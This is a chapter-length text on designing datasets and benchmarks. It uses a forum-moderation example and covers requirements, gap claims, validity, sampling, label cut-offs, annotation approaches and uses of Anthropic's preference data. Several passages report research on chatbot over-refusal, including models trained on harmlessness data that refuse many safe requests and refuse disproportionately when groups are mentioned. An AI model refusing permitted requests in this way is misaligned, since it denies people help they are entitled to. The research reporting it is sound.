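Filling in the fields reveals problems while they are easy to fix. The operators planned to label each comment "abusive" or "not abusive", but they want the model to rank comments, and a mild insult and a death threat would get the same label. If moderators need to see threats first, the labels have to distinguish threats from other abuse. The entry under "role" means that the operators will need other data for testing, since a collection that is half abuse cannot be used to measure how well the model works on a queue in which abuse is rare.

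The setting is easy to leave out because it seems obvious to the people who work in it. In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, the testing specialist Cizek retells an experiment in which men and women packed golf balls from an assembly line. The line stood very close to the workers, which favoured people with shorter arms, so the women were faster on average. That result was accurate for that assembly line, but it partly reflected arm length, so it would have been wrong to treat it as a measure of packing speed in general.

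The decision field can show that nobody needs the data. In *AI Competitions and Benchmarks*, Egele, Jacques Junior and colleagues (2024) advise teams to ask at the start whether collecting data will solve the problem. If the moderators already read every comment within an hour, a ranking would change little, and the operators would do better to recruit another volunteer.

### Writing the requirements first

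Hutchinson and colleagues at Google put such decisions into a requirements specification, a document that software engineers write before they build a program. Their template starts with a brief vision of the data and the problem that motivates it. The producer then lists the intended uses and the non-intended uses, with a reason to avoid each non-intended use. Later fields set requirements for the sources, the individual examples, the overall mixture, the labelling and the sharing of the data. The producer also makes up two or three typical examples to show what the data should look like.

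For each use, intended or not, Hutchinson and colleagues suggest recording who makes the decision, whom it affects, and what happens, where, when and why. Another field lists the people the producer consulted and explains how conflicts between their needs were settled. On the forum, moderators may want every insult near the top of the queue, while members who trade rude jokes with friends may want to be left alone. If the operators do not choose between these needs in advance, the annotators will have to choose for each comment, and they will probably choose differently from one another.

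A purpose written after collection tends to describe the data instead of guiding what is collected. The writer already knows what the dataset contains and will pick a purpose that it meets. Suppose the operators had downloaded the comments that were easiest to get, which came from threads that members had reported. They could truthfully write that the dataset is "for studying abuse in reported threads", although nobody had wanted to study that. Hutchinson and colleagues associate such post hoc justification with datasets developed hastily or opportunistically. They warn that it can also happen early on, when people write the requirements to fit a dataset they already have in mind.

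Writing requirements before collecting data also makes it possible for the dataset to fail them. A producer who writes requirements after seeing the data can choose ones it already meets. Hutchinson and colleagues want testers to check the finished dataset against each requirement, ideally with a pass or fail result. If a requirement is hard to test, they take that as a sign that it was unclear.

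In *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements*, Peng, Heyn and Horkoff (2025) worked backwards, extracting requirements from 20 finished datasheets and model cards. They found plenty of usable material, which could help engineers fitting a dataset or model into a larger system. But they excluded statements about desired features that did not yet exist, and before collection every requirement is such a statement. Their method can therefore recover what a dataset does, but not what its producers wanted and failed to get.

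Requirements can still change during development. Egele and colleagues describe dataset development as a repeated cycle and advise teams to complete one quick pass through it first, because some flaws appear only late. For example, a team may discover after an online survey that it forgot to ask for consent and cannot use the answers. An honest revision, unlike a post hoc justification, leaves a record of what changed. The template from Hutchinson and colleagues includes a dated changelog, so a reader could see that the operators had once required 500 threats and dropped the requirement after finding 40.

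The argument for writing requirements before collecting data rests mainly on the parallel with software. Hutchinson and colleagues do not compare datasets built with and without a specification, so the size of the benefit is unknown. But a specification of a few pages takes little effort to write.

### Finding the gap

Once the requirements exist, the producer can list the candidate datasets and record what each one fails to support. The design template from Hutchinson and colleagues has a table for this, with a column for each related dataset and a row for how it falls short. They also want the producer to describe the search. Readers need to know where the producer looked, because a statement that no suitable dataset exists can only mean that the search found none. Egele and colleagues suggest starting with Google's Dataset Search, Kaggle, Hugging Face and a few other large collections.

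The forum operators might end up with a table like this:

| Candidate | What it fails to support | What the operators could do |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 labelled comments from news sites | Recognising the forum's own slang, and insults that depend on the previous comment | Train a model on it and test the model on forum comments |
| The forum's log of removed comments | Telling abuse from spam, since moderators removed both | Relabel the log and add harmless comments |
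| Labelled messages from a gaming chat | Judging comments longer than a sentence | Drop it |

Egele and colleagues compare the ways of using old data to the ways of using an old plastic bottle. Refilling the bottle is reuse, where both the data and the purpose stay the same. Putting it under a leaking pipe is repurposing, where the purpose changes and the data may need new labels. Breaking it down to make plastic boxes is recycling, where the producer reshapes the data entirely. They give First Impressions, a set of video clips with labels for the speakers' personality traits, as an example of repurposing. A second version kept the recordings but added transcripts and a new label about job interviews, to support research on models that can explain their answers.

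Experts disagree about whether to try reusing existing data or collecting new data first. Hutchinson and colleagues see little reason to build a new dataset when an existing one, or a combination, meets the requirements. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 language model benchmarks, finds that about two fifths reused data from earlier ones, and recommends new data over old. A language model may have seen old questions during training, and those questions were written to meet someone else's needs. For instance, the American mathematics competition AIME does not allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to handle on paper. A model's score on AIME questions therefore does not predict how well it calculates with large numbers.

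Most of the disagreement comes from the different roles of the data. Bean and colleagues are writing about tests, which lose their value when a model has already been trained on the answers. Training data don't have this problem, so the forum operators could relabel an old collection if it met their requirements.

### Writing the gap as a claim that could be false

Suppose the operators decide to build a new dataset and justify it by writing, "No large dataset of forum abuse exists." This gives readers almost nothing to check. The operators have not said how large "large" is or what goes wrong with a smaller dataset, and any big pile of insults would fill the gap. A stronger statement would be:

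"When we train a model on the public news-site comments, more than a third of our forum's abusive comments fall outside the top tenth of the queue, mostly because the model misses both our slang and insults that depend on the previous comment."

This could be false, and the operators can find out before they collect 10,000 comments. They label 2,000 recent comments from the forum, of which perhaps 100 are abusive, and have the model rank them. If only ten of the abusive comments fall outside the top tenth of the ranking, the gap does not exist and the operators can use the news-site data. If 60 do, they have good evidence for the gap, and the missed comments show them what to collect. A result near 33 would be inconclusive with so small a sample.

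A shortage of data can also be a real gap if the producer shows what more data would achieve. Egele and colleagues mention learning curves, which plot a model's performance against the amount of training data. If errors are still falling when the model has used all the existing examples, more of the same should help. If the curve has flattened by then, something other than the amount of data is limiting performance.

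Dataset papers make both kinds of claim. According to Raji and colleagues, ImageNet's creators emphasised its size, with 20 times as many categories and 100 times as many images as the popular benchmarks of the time. SuperGLUE, the successor to a well-known set of language tests called GLUE, gives a more specific reason. GLUE's tasks all involved classifying single sentences or pairs of sentences, so SuperGLUE added other formats, such as answering questions about a text. Anyone can check that claim about GLUE by reading its tasks.

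*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis that sorted 194,955 benchmark questions by the model capabilities listed under the European Union's AI Act and found none on evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. A single counterexample would refute this claim of a gap. The count does not show that written questions would be a good way to test for these capabilities, so a producer who wanted to fill the gap would still have to define the task.

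A later test supported at least one gap claim. Safety researchers had benchmarks for whether chatbots refuse harmful requests, but a chatbot that refuses everything would get a perfect score. They therefore built separate benchmarks for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that models with better refusal scores tended to have worse over-refusal scores. Someone who chose a chatbot by refusal scores alone would have tended to pick an overcautious one.

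Such comparisons are less common than they should be. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) lists explaining how a benchmark differs from related ones among its 46 good practices, but only 35.2% of the papers reviewed by Bean and colleagues compared their benchmark with others on a similar subject. Producers also have a selfish reason to make these comparisons. Koch and colleagues found that research communities often build their own datasets but then use borrowed ones more, so a producer who cannot explain what the borrowed datasets fail to do is likely to lose users to them.

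### Validity belongs to a use

A dataset that fills a real gap may still not support the conclusions that people draw from it. Educational testers have worked on this problem for much longer than AI researchers. Three American professional associations have published joint standards for tests since 1966, and one of them, NCME, calls these the gold standard worldwide in *Testing Standards*. The current edition defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of test scores for a proposed use, so a test can be valid for one use and not for another. An arithmetic exam, for example, may be good evidence of who needs extra lessons but poor evidence of who would make a good accountant. The Buros Center for Testing's summary of the 1999 edition lists a clear statement of recommended uses among the things every test must have.

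*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, follows the measurement theorist Michael Kane in describing validation as a chain of inferences from a performance to a score, then to similar tasks, to the real setting, and finally to a decision. Suppose the forum's finished model puts 90 of 100 abusive test comments in the top tenth of the queue. To call this a 90% success, the operators must assume that the labels are right. To expect the same result on other comments, they must assume that the test comments were typical. They must also assume that the result will carry over to the real queue, where members may start misspelling their insults to get past the model. And if moderators stop reading the bottom half of the queue, the operators must assume that the forum can tolerate the abuse that ends up there. If the first three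 assumptions hold but the last does not, the same score supports one use of the model but not another.

Cizek thinks the official definition conflates two questions that need different evidence: what a score means, and whether anyone should use it for a given decision. Experts can show that a biology exam covers the syllabus, but this does not show whether schools should withhold diplomas from pupils who fail it. If the exam made more pupils drop out, that would be a reason against the diploma rule, but the exam would still measure biology equally well.

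The dispute is partly about the word "validity", since Cizek also wants testers to write down the intended meaning and use before they look for evidence. But his distinction is useful to producers, who can often show what their labels mean but rarely know the consequences of someone else's decision. The forum operators can check whether two moderators agree on which comments are abusive. Another forum that wanted to ban members automatically would need its own evidence about wrongful bans.

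Raji and colleagues apply the principle to benchmarks that people treat as measures of general ability. The title of their paper comes from a children's book in which Grover, a Muppet, visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world and finds rooms for carrots and for things that can tickle you. They think the tasks in GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) are nearly as arbitrary as those rooms. Its creators chose the tasks from 30 proposals gathered in an informal survey of colleagues, and dropped some for practical reasons such as licensing trouble. A good score shows that a model can perform across those particular English tasks, but it is weak evidence that the model understands language. When one of Microsoft's models beat the human score on SuperGLUE in January 2021, the company called this "an important milestone toward general AI", a claim for which such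 a score is even weaker evidence.

Many producers of language model benchmarks now define what they want to measure. Bean and colleagues found a definition in 78.2% of the papers they reviewed, though nearly half of these definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to. These percentages are rough, because the reviewers agreed only moderately on the 46 papers that two of them read.

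A benchmark with a clear purpose can still measure something else. BBQ is a set of questions for detecting social bias. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that the question can't be answered. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. When Desai and colleagues ranked models by their accuracy on BBQ, the ranking resembled those from reasoning benchmarks more than those from other bias benchmarks. The average correlation was 0.15 higher (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23).

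Developers often report BBQ accuracy as their only result on bias, so readers may mistake better reasoning for less prejudice. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) calls such benchmarks traps, because their stated goals sound like what the user needs. BBQ also has a separate bias score, which developers report less often. How well the same questions support a conclusion about bias therefore depends on the scoring, which is hard to express if validity is a property of the dataset.

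Desai and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their method, which is that strong models tend to do well on most benchmarks, so some correlation between BBQ and reasoning would appear anyway. Bias may also consist of several things that are not correlated, in which case the bias benchmarks could disagree without any of them being faulty. Still, the gym question makes the researchers' explanation plausible, and that explanation would have been easier to test if the producers of each benchmark had written down exactly what they meant by bias.

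### Datasets without a single task

The procedure described so far suits a dataset with one task or a few, but it is harder to apply to the huge text collections that developers use to train language models. A model learns from them by predicting the next word, which hardly anyone wants for its own sake. The same model may later translate, write programs or answer medical questions, and nobody chose the texts with all of these uses in mind. A producer who tried to list every task in advance would miss most of them.

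Unplanned uses have also been among the great successes of machine learning. Engineers with too few pictures often use transfer learning, training a model on ImageNet first and then adapting it to their own categories. According to Barocas and colleagues, this is often how the competition version of ImageNet contributes to real products. Few people would have predicted this from its contents, since 118 of its 1,000 categories are dog breeds and only three are kinds of people (grooms, baseball players and scuba divers). The gap that ImageNet's creators claimed to fill was mostly a lack of large datasets, yet even Raji and colleagues, who criticise its use as a general benchmark, write that it was necessary for the current deep learning movement.

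Scientific norms favour reuse too. Egele and colleagues recommend the FAIR principles, under which researchers should make their data findable, accessible, interoperable (able to work with other data and software) and reusable. On this view, a public dataset is valuable partly because of uses its producer cannot foresee, and too much emphasis on the intended use might discourage people from trying others. Hutchinson and colleagues partly agree. They write that a dataset's future is impossible to predict, and want people to judge requirements by how much, and how well, others use the data over many years.

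These are good reasons not to treat a dataset's stated purpose as a limit on its use, but they are not reasons to leave the purpose unstated. A person with an unforeseen use in mind needs to know the original purpose more than anyone else, because it explains why the data look the way they do. For example, Barocas and colleagues explain that ImageNet's many dogs reflect an interest in telling similar categories apart. Someone who knows this will not mistake the images for a representative sample of what people photograph.

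The success of transfer learning is also little evidence that benchmarks can safely be reused for other purposes. An engineer who borrows training data can test the model on the new task, so data that doesn't help wastes some time and computing power. But when researchers borrow a benchmark, they usually have no further test to show them it was the wrong one. In the MRI studies described earlier, researchers both trained and tested their algorithms on processed pictures, so the scores looked excellent. A vague or very broad purpose is therefore much less dangerous for training data than for test data.

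The producer of a general text collection can still fill in several of the task fields. The role is training, and it helps to add that nobody should test a model on these texts, since many models will have seen them. The population consists of the languages, years and kinds of source, together with whatever the producer filtered out. The decision field may have to stay empty, but the producer can name the abilities that the data should improve, which gives the gap statement something to be wrong about. For example, the makers of an imaginary Swahili collection could write:

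"We made this collection to train general language models. Models trained on the existing collections answer questions in Swahili less accurately than the same questions in English, and we expect these texts to narrow the difference. Most of the texts come from news sites, so they do not show how people speak or what most Swahili speakers think."

A developer can check the claim about accuracy by training one model with the collection and another without it. Turning the better model into a medical assistant would take further datasets to train and test the assistant. Those datasets do have a particular task, and their producer can fill in all six fields.

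## How the intended use shapes sampling, labels and processing

After defining the task, a producer must decide which examples to collect, what the labels mean, how annotators should apply them and what to keep afterwards. Choices that suit the intended use often make the data worse for other uses. *Include reader-centric use cases*, one of Google's guides to writing data cards, gives the example of an object-detection dataset, which probably lacks what a face detector needs even if faces appear in its pictures. Users can repair some of these losses, for instance by relabelling the pictures, but others are permanent.

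### Sampling

The forum operators want half of their 10,000 comments to be abusive because a model needs many examples of abuse to learn from. If only 2% of the forum's comments are abusive in a quiet week, a random sample of 10,000 would contain about 200 abusive ones, and annotators would have to read about 250,000 comments to find 5,000. Hate speech in particular can be even rarer. *NaijaHate* (2024), a study of Nigerian Twitter, reports that about 0.16% of a random sample of 30,000 tweets were hateful. That is roughly 48 tweets, too few to train a model on.

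The operators already know that they need other data for testing, and a calculation shows how misleading the half-and-half mixture would be. Suppose the finished model flags 90% of abusive comments and, by mistake, 10% of the others. Its precision is the share of flagged comments that are in fact abusive:

| | Balanced dataset | Live comments |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive comments | 5,000 | 200 |
| Other comments | 5,000 | 9,800 |
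| Flagged correctly | 4,500 | 180 |
| Flagged wrongly | 500 | 980 |
| Precision | 90% | 15.5% |

In general,

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

where p is the share of comments that are abusive, r is the share of abusive comments that the model flags, and f is the share of other comments that it flags. The calculation assumes that r and f are the same on live comments as in the dataset. Precision falls only because there are now 49 harmless comments for every abusive one. At the rate of hate speech in the Nigerian sample, it would be 1.4%.

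Whether 15.5% is good enough depends on the use. Moderators who read the 1,160 flagged comments will find 180 abusive ones, while 1,160 comments picked at random would contain about 23. The model therefore saves them a lot of reading. If the forum banned the writer of every flagged comment, more than five in six bans would be wrong.

The mixture also distorts the model's probabilities. On balanced data, a 90% chance of abuse means odds of 9 to 1. In the live queue the starting odds of abuse are 49 times lower, so the same comment has odds of 9 to 49, or a 15.5% chance. A user who knows both mixtures can make this correction. It lowers every score but keeps their order, so balanced data are better suited to a model used to rank comments than to one used to act on those above a fixed probability.

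The assumption that both rates carry over is probably too optimistic. *HateDay* (2024), which tested hate speech detectors on a random sample of tweets, reports that the usual academic datasets largely overestimate how well the detectors work, especially for non-European languages. One reason is that detectors give high scores to posts that are merely offensive, and these greatly outnumber hateful posts, by about ten to one in the Nigerian sample. If the forum operators fill the harmless half of their dataset with polite comments, they will underestimate the false alarm rate. If the model wrongly flags 20% of harmless live comments instead of 10%, precision would drop to 8.4%.

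The operators could find the abusive half quickly by searching for known insults, but a model trained on the results may learn little about abuse in other words. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) describes a dataset collected without such a filter. For every 100 hateful posts containing a known hate word, it had about 15 that contained none. A dataset built only from keyword searches would have missed those 15, and its test scores wouldn't reveal the omission because the test split would lack such posts too.

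Collecting more of the same kind of data does not necessarily help. *HateDay* found that detectors did better where the targets of hate in academic datasets matched the targets on Twitter, but found no such relationship between performance and the amount of data. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the operators should check which members get abused before they search for examples.

A producer can avoid much of the conflict between training and testing by drawing a separate sample for each. In *NaijaHate*, the researchers trained models on samples chosen to contain more hate and tested them on the random sample of 30,000 tweets. Because the random sample had so few hateful tweets, they added a second test. They ran ten models on 100 million tweets and had annotators label 200 of each model's high-scoring tweets, which gave them many more hateful examples for comparing the models.

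The forum operators' test data could be a random sample of live comments. With 2,000 comments they would have about 40 abusive ones, so a measured catch rate of 90% could easily be off by nine percentage points. With 10,000 they would have about 200, and the margin would shrink to about four points. They could also use these labels to estimate how common abuse is.

Place and time are sampling choices too. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) trained models on survey data from one American state to predict who earns more than $50,000, then tested them in the other states. Accuracy changed unpredictably, as did the gap between racial groups in how often the models predicted a high income. A model trained on national data from 2014 was slightly less accurate on data from later years, while the gap stayed almost constant. A dataset from one state can therefore be adequate for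 that state for several years without being suitable for its neighbour. Time matters more for other tasks. Google's *Limitations, Benefits, and Uses*, a worksheet for dataset teams, gives the example of ten-year-old data on credit card fraud, which are no longer valid because people now use their cards differently.

### Where to draw the line between labels

Dataset producers create many labels by splitting a quantity into two classes at a threshold. A well-documented case is Adult, a dataset of 48,842 people from a 1994 US Census Bureau survey. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year from facts such as age, education and occupation. Adult also records sex and race, which helped make it a standard test for methods that aim to make algorithms fairer. Ding and colleagues counted more than 300 papers on fairness that used it.

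In 1994, $50,000 was a high income. The median was $26,000, and 76% of people earned less than the cut-off. Among Black people the figure was 88%, and among women it was 89%. A model that answered "below" for everyone would therefore have been right more often about Black people and women than about the population as a whole. Ding and colleagues found the same pattern in an ordinary statistical model trained on Adult:

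| Group | Share earning less than $50,000 | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 76% | 85% |
| Black people | 88% | 91.4% |
| Women | 89% | 92.7% |

The model beats the constant answer by only about three or four points for Black people and women, compared with nine points overall. A researcher who looked only at the accuracy column might still think the model unusually fair, because models often do worse for historically disadvantaged groups. The comparison with the constant answer is approximate, since the shares describe the American population rather than the people in the dataset.

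To measure how much the cut-off affects research results, Ding and colleagues needed the actual incomes, which Adult does not contain. Its documentation gives the source only as the "1994 Census database", which could mean any of several Census Bureau databases. The researchers identified the right survey and matched Adult's columns one by one against more than 400 candidate variables. The reconstruction has 49,531 people and includes each person's income in dollars.

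They then varied the cut-off from $6,000 to about $70,000, trained a new model at each value and applied three common methods for making its predictions fairer. One of their measures was demographic parity, which requires the model to predict a high income equally often for each group. Achieving it reduced accuracy significantly more with a cut-off near $25,000 than with one near $50,000. This is probably because few people in any group earn more than $50,000, so a method can equalise the predictions by changing relatively few of them. Researchers who tested their methods only on Adult could easily have concluded that making predictions fairer reduces accuracy only slightly.

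The cut-off also changed how the measures related to each other. Equal opportunity requires the model to correctly identify the same share of high earners in each group. With one of the three methods, enforcing demographic parity led to larger violations of equal opportunity as the cut-off rose. At the highest cut-offs, there were so few high earners that uncertainty made it hard to compare the methods on equal opportunity.

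A cut-off at $50,000 would be a sensible choice for someone who has to make a decision at exactly that income. It is a poor choice for a general test of fairness methods, whose results should not depend on an arbitrary number. The remedy is to publish the income itself and let users choose the cut-off, because they can't recover an income of $31,400 from the label "below $50,000".

Ding and colleagues released new datasets from a larger and more recent census survey, along with software that lets users define other tasks. Their main income task keeps the $50,000 cut-off so that it can replace Adult directly, but they also offer other cut-offs. The $50,000 cut-off splits the 2018 data more evenly than it split Adult, so always giving the more common answer is right only 63.1% of the time. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness*, published three years later, uses the new tasks but still includes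 Adult, which it describes as one of the field's de facto benchmarks.

The forum operators could apply this lesson by having annotators rate each comment's severity from 0 to 4. The operators could train their own model on the full scale, while a stricter forum could count every rating above 0 as abuse. Rating severity takes longer than answering yes or no, and annotators will probably disagree more often about whether a comment is a 2 or a 3 than about whether it is abusive.

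### Annotators' own views or one rule

People disagree about what counts as abuse, so a dataset's producer has to decide how to handle the disagreement. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two approaches. In descriptive labelling, annotators give their own opinion, and the dataset works like a detailed survey. In prescriptive labelling, they apply a written rule whether or not they agree with it.

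Descriptive labels suit research on who finds what offensive. Earlier studies found, for example, that annotators who are not Black are more likely to rate African American English as toxic. Descriptive labels can also help a company estimate how many users would accept a decision. Prescriptive labels suit a moderation team that has to enforce a content policy consistently. Röttger and colleagues argue that a producer should choose between the two approaches according to the intended use, since they consider neither better in general.

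To show how much the instructions matter, they randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The descriptive group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The prescriptive group used detailed guidelines to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. A control group answered the prescriptive question with only a short definition.

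| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The control group is the most instructive for producers because its members had a definition in front of them and still disagreed about as much as the descriptive group, whose members were giving personal opinions. The two groups also did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. A producer who supplies a one-sentence definition and expects consistent labels will probably collect personal opinions instead, from annotators who were not chosen to represent any particular population.

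Annotators can agree closely with each other while applying a bad rule. If the guidelines required them to mark every post containing a swear word as hateful, their agreement would be excellent, but the labels would be useless. Even so, writing the rule down lets outsiders see it and object to it.

Each approach has drawbacks. Good guidelines take expertise and many revisions, and gaps always remain. A whistleblower's copy of Facebook's rules for moderators ran to 300 pages. A descriptive dataset needs dozens or hundreds of annotators for each example to represent a population. One study that Röttger and colleagues mention collected opinions from 641 people, but on only 15 examples. At 30 annotators per comment, the forum's 10,000 comments would require 300,000 judgements.

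The two approaches also treat disagreement differently. When annotators apply a rule, disagreement means that someone made a mistake or that the guidelines are unclear, and the producer can fix either. When a survey asks for their opinions, disagreement may be what the producer wants to learn about, although a sincere opinion can be hard to tell from a slip. Combining a survey's labels by majority vote discards the minority views it was meant to record.

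The forum operators need prescriptive labels, because their moderators enforce one set of rules. A forum with different rules would therefore have to relabel the comments, and a sociologist could not use the labels to study what members find abusive. Publishing each annotator's labels separately would not help the sociologist much, because the annotators applied the rules instead of giving their own opinions.

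### The better answer may not be a good one

Anthropic made the opposite choice about instructions for its HH-RLHF preference data, as described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The researchers wanted to evaluate training techniques, not to prescribe what "helpful" and "harmless" mean, so they mostly let annotators interpret the words for themselves. They hoped this would make the data more varied. When they later compared their own judgements with the annotators', the average agreement was only about 63%, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

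Annotators chatted with a language model, which offered two answers at each turn. In the helpfulness task they asked for advice or assistance and picked the better answer. In the harmlessness task they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the more harmful answer, which the conversation then continued from. In the published data, the "chosen" answer for this task is the one they did not pick, which is less harmful than the other but may still be harmful.

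Bai and colleagues used these comparisons to train a preference model, which gives any answer a score that predicts how people would judge it. They then trained a chatbot by reinforcement learning, a process of trial and error that rewards high-scoring answers. The preference model needs only comparisons. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, shows why:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

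Here a and b are the scores of the two answers. People will prefer A about 73% of the time whether the scores are 2 and 1 or −7 and −8, because the probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Two excellent answers can therefore produce the same data as two terrible ones, and comparing answers to the same question, however many times, won't show how good either one is.

Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, checked what the chosen answers are like. They read a random tenth of the 42,000 conversations chosen as more harmless:

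| Verdict on the conversation | Share |
|---|---|
| Acceptable: the model declined or explained the harm | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful: the model misunderstood, repeated the question or produced nonsense | 44.5% |
| Harmful: the model complied or expressed hateful views | 43.7% |

Only one person read each conversation, so the exact shares are uncertain, but acceptable answers would still be a minority even if the errors were large. Most of these answers are unsuitable as examples of how a chatbot should behave. Comparisons between them can still be correct, since a nonsensical answer may well be less harmful than instructions for a crime.

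Bai and colleagues steered the harmlessness conversations towards worse answers to explore bad behaviour thoroughly. They warn in the original paper that this is "likely not ideal for teaching good behavior", which was also part of their aim. They advise people who want to train harmless chatbots to collect conversations in which users mostly choose the more beneficial answer.

#### Imitating the chosen answers

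A well-known paper used the chosen answers as examples to imitate, and it worked. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced a method, DPO for short, that trains a chatbot directly on comparisons without a separate preference model. DPO makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected answer less likely, measured against a reference copy of the model. Ideally the reference is the model that wrote the answers in the dataset. For Anthropic's data no such model was available, so Rafailov and colleagues made a substitute in two steps:

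1. They took Pythia-2.8B, a small general language model, and fine-tuned it on the chosen answers alone. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, in this case to reproduce given answers.
2. They used the result as the reference and trained with DPO on the full pairs.

In the first step, the better of two answers served as a model answer, which the comparisons alone cannot justify. But this step was only meant to make the reference model write more like the dataset, and the second step still used the comparisons as comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues then had GPT-4 judge whether the finished model's answers were more helpful than the chosen answers in the test split. DPO improved on the chosen answers, while imitation alone did not. The only method that did about as well was to generate 128 answers to every question and pick the best, which takes too much computation for normal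 use.

The same off-label step can do damage when the model is better than the data. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, took a public preference dataset and kept only answers from models weaker than the ones they wanted to train. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a finished chatbot, in two ways and averaged its scores on eight benchmarks:

| Training | Average score |
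|---|---|
| None | 63.9 |
| Imitating the chosen answers | 56.1 |
| DPO on the pairs | 64.5 |

A toy experiment by Geng and colleagues makes the reason clearer. A smaller Llama model wrote 5.9 bold headings per answer on average. After they trained it to imitate answers with three headings, it wrote 4.4. When they used DPO to make it prefer three headings to two, it wrote 81.1 and turned nearly every word into a heading. Imitation moved the model towards the number of headings in the examples, whereas the comparisons trained it to write more headings without setting a limit.

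These results are consistent with each other if imitation helps a model only when the answers it copies are better than its own. Pythia-2.8B had not been trained as a chatbot, and most of the answers in Anthropic's data came from models with 52 billion parameters, nearly twenty times as many, so copying them probably improved it. Copying the same answers could do much more harm to a current chatbot. Whether an off-label use works can thus depend on the user's model as well as the data, and a producer cannot know what models people will have in a few years.

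GPT-4's verdicts also concerned helpfulness, so they are weak evidence about harm. Chehbouni and colleagues followed the same two steps with three older models and tested them on safe and unsafe requests. Models trained on only the helpfulness data refused at most 1.4% of unsafe requests. Training on the full dataset raised this to between 44% and 63%, but the models also refused 16% to 34% of safe requests. The test detected refusals by phrases such as "I'm sorry", so it also counted some answers that only apologised for not understanding the question. One model had learned to give these answers, which resembled the failed answers in the data.

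The full dataset mentions some groups, such as Muslims and Jews, more often in the harmlessness part than in the helpfulness part. One model trained on it refused 92% of safe requests that mentioned African Americans, compared with 20% of those that mentioned older people. Removing every conversation whose prompt named a group generally reduced these refusals, which supports the idea that the models had learned to associate the groups with harm. The experiment does not separate the effect of imitating the chosen answers from the effect of the comparisons.

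Many researchers use Anthropic's data for work that isn't mainly about safety. Chehbouni and colleagues found that fewer than half of 100 prominent papers citing the work were about safety, and that most used the data to compare training methods or cited the work as background. They call this intriguing because the dataset was made to reduce harm, but comparing training methods is close to what Bai and colleagues said they wanted to do. It is riskier to train a public chatbot on the harmlessness data and assume that the chatbot will be safe.

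### Raw or processed data

Processing can remove information that the intended use doesn't need but another use does. Gebru and colleagues give the example of converting text into a "bag of words", which lists each word in a text and how many times it occurs. This format is compact and often good enough for sorting texts by subject, but unsuitable for any task that depends on word order. On the forum, "He is not an idiot, you are" and "You are not an idiot, he is" would become the same entry, although only the first insults the person it answers.

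Smaller changes can also remove useful information. Converting everything to lower case hides shouting, and correcting the spelling removes the misspellings that members use to get past a filter. The operators decided earlier that their model must recognise abuse that depends on context, which it could not do if they saved each comment without the one before it.

More annotators can correct bad labels, but they can't restore lost information. The databases in the MRI studies described earlier had kept only finished pictures, so nobody could recover the scanner's measurements. The Adult dataset gave only whether each person's income was above $50,000, but the Census Bureau had kept the actual incomes, so Ding and colleagues could go back to them 27 years after the survey.

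Gebru and colleagues ask producers whether they saved the raw data "to support unanticipated future uses", and whether the processing software is available. They do not estimate the cost of saving raw data. For text, storage is rarely an obstacle, since 10,000 comments of 100 words each take up about six megabytes. Video or medical scans can cost much more to store.

The more serious risk is to the people in the data, because raw forum comments may include names, addresses and posts that members have since deleted. The operators may also have promised to delete everything after a year, and Gebru and colleagues ask producers to state any such limit and how they will enforce it. An unknown future use is a weak reason to break that promise or to publish addresses that moderators don't need.

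The operators can keep the raw data without publishing it. They could release the comments with names removed but spelling, capitals and thread order intact, together with the program that removed the names, and hold the originals in a restricted archive until the promised deletion date. Until then, someone with a new use in mind could ask them to run a different program on the originals. This takes the operators some work and helps only if they are still around to answer, but it preserves most of the benefit of keeping the raw data at much less risk to members. If they cannot protect an archive, deleting the originals is better, and they should disclose the deletion.

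### Choices and the uses they close off

Dataset teams using Google's worksheet take one attribute of their data at a time and write down its benefits, where those benefits end, which uses the attribute makes suitable or unsuitable, and what users could do about its limits. The following table covers the choices above in a similar way.

| Choice | What it suits | What it closes off | How a user could reopen it |
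|---|---|---|---|
| Half the comments abusive | Training a model to rank comments | Estimating how common abuse is, or reading test precision as live precision | Label a random sample of live comments |
| Abuse found by keyword | Collecting obvious abuse quickly | Measuring how well a model finds abuse in other words | Collect more comments without the keywords |
| Data from one place | A model for that place | Assuming the same accuracy or fairness elsewhere | Test on data from the new place |
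| A quantity cut into two labels | Decisions at that cut-off | Studying any other cut-off | Recover the original quantity, if someone kept it |
| One written rule for annotators | Enforcing that rule consistently | Studying people's own views, or enforcing a different rule | Relabel the examples |
| Annotators' own views | Studying disagreement | Training a model to apply one specified rule | Relabel the examples under that rule |
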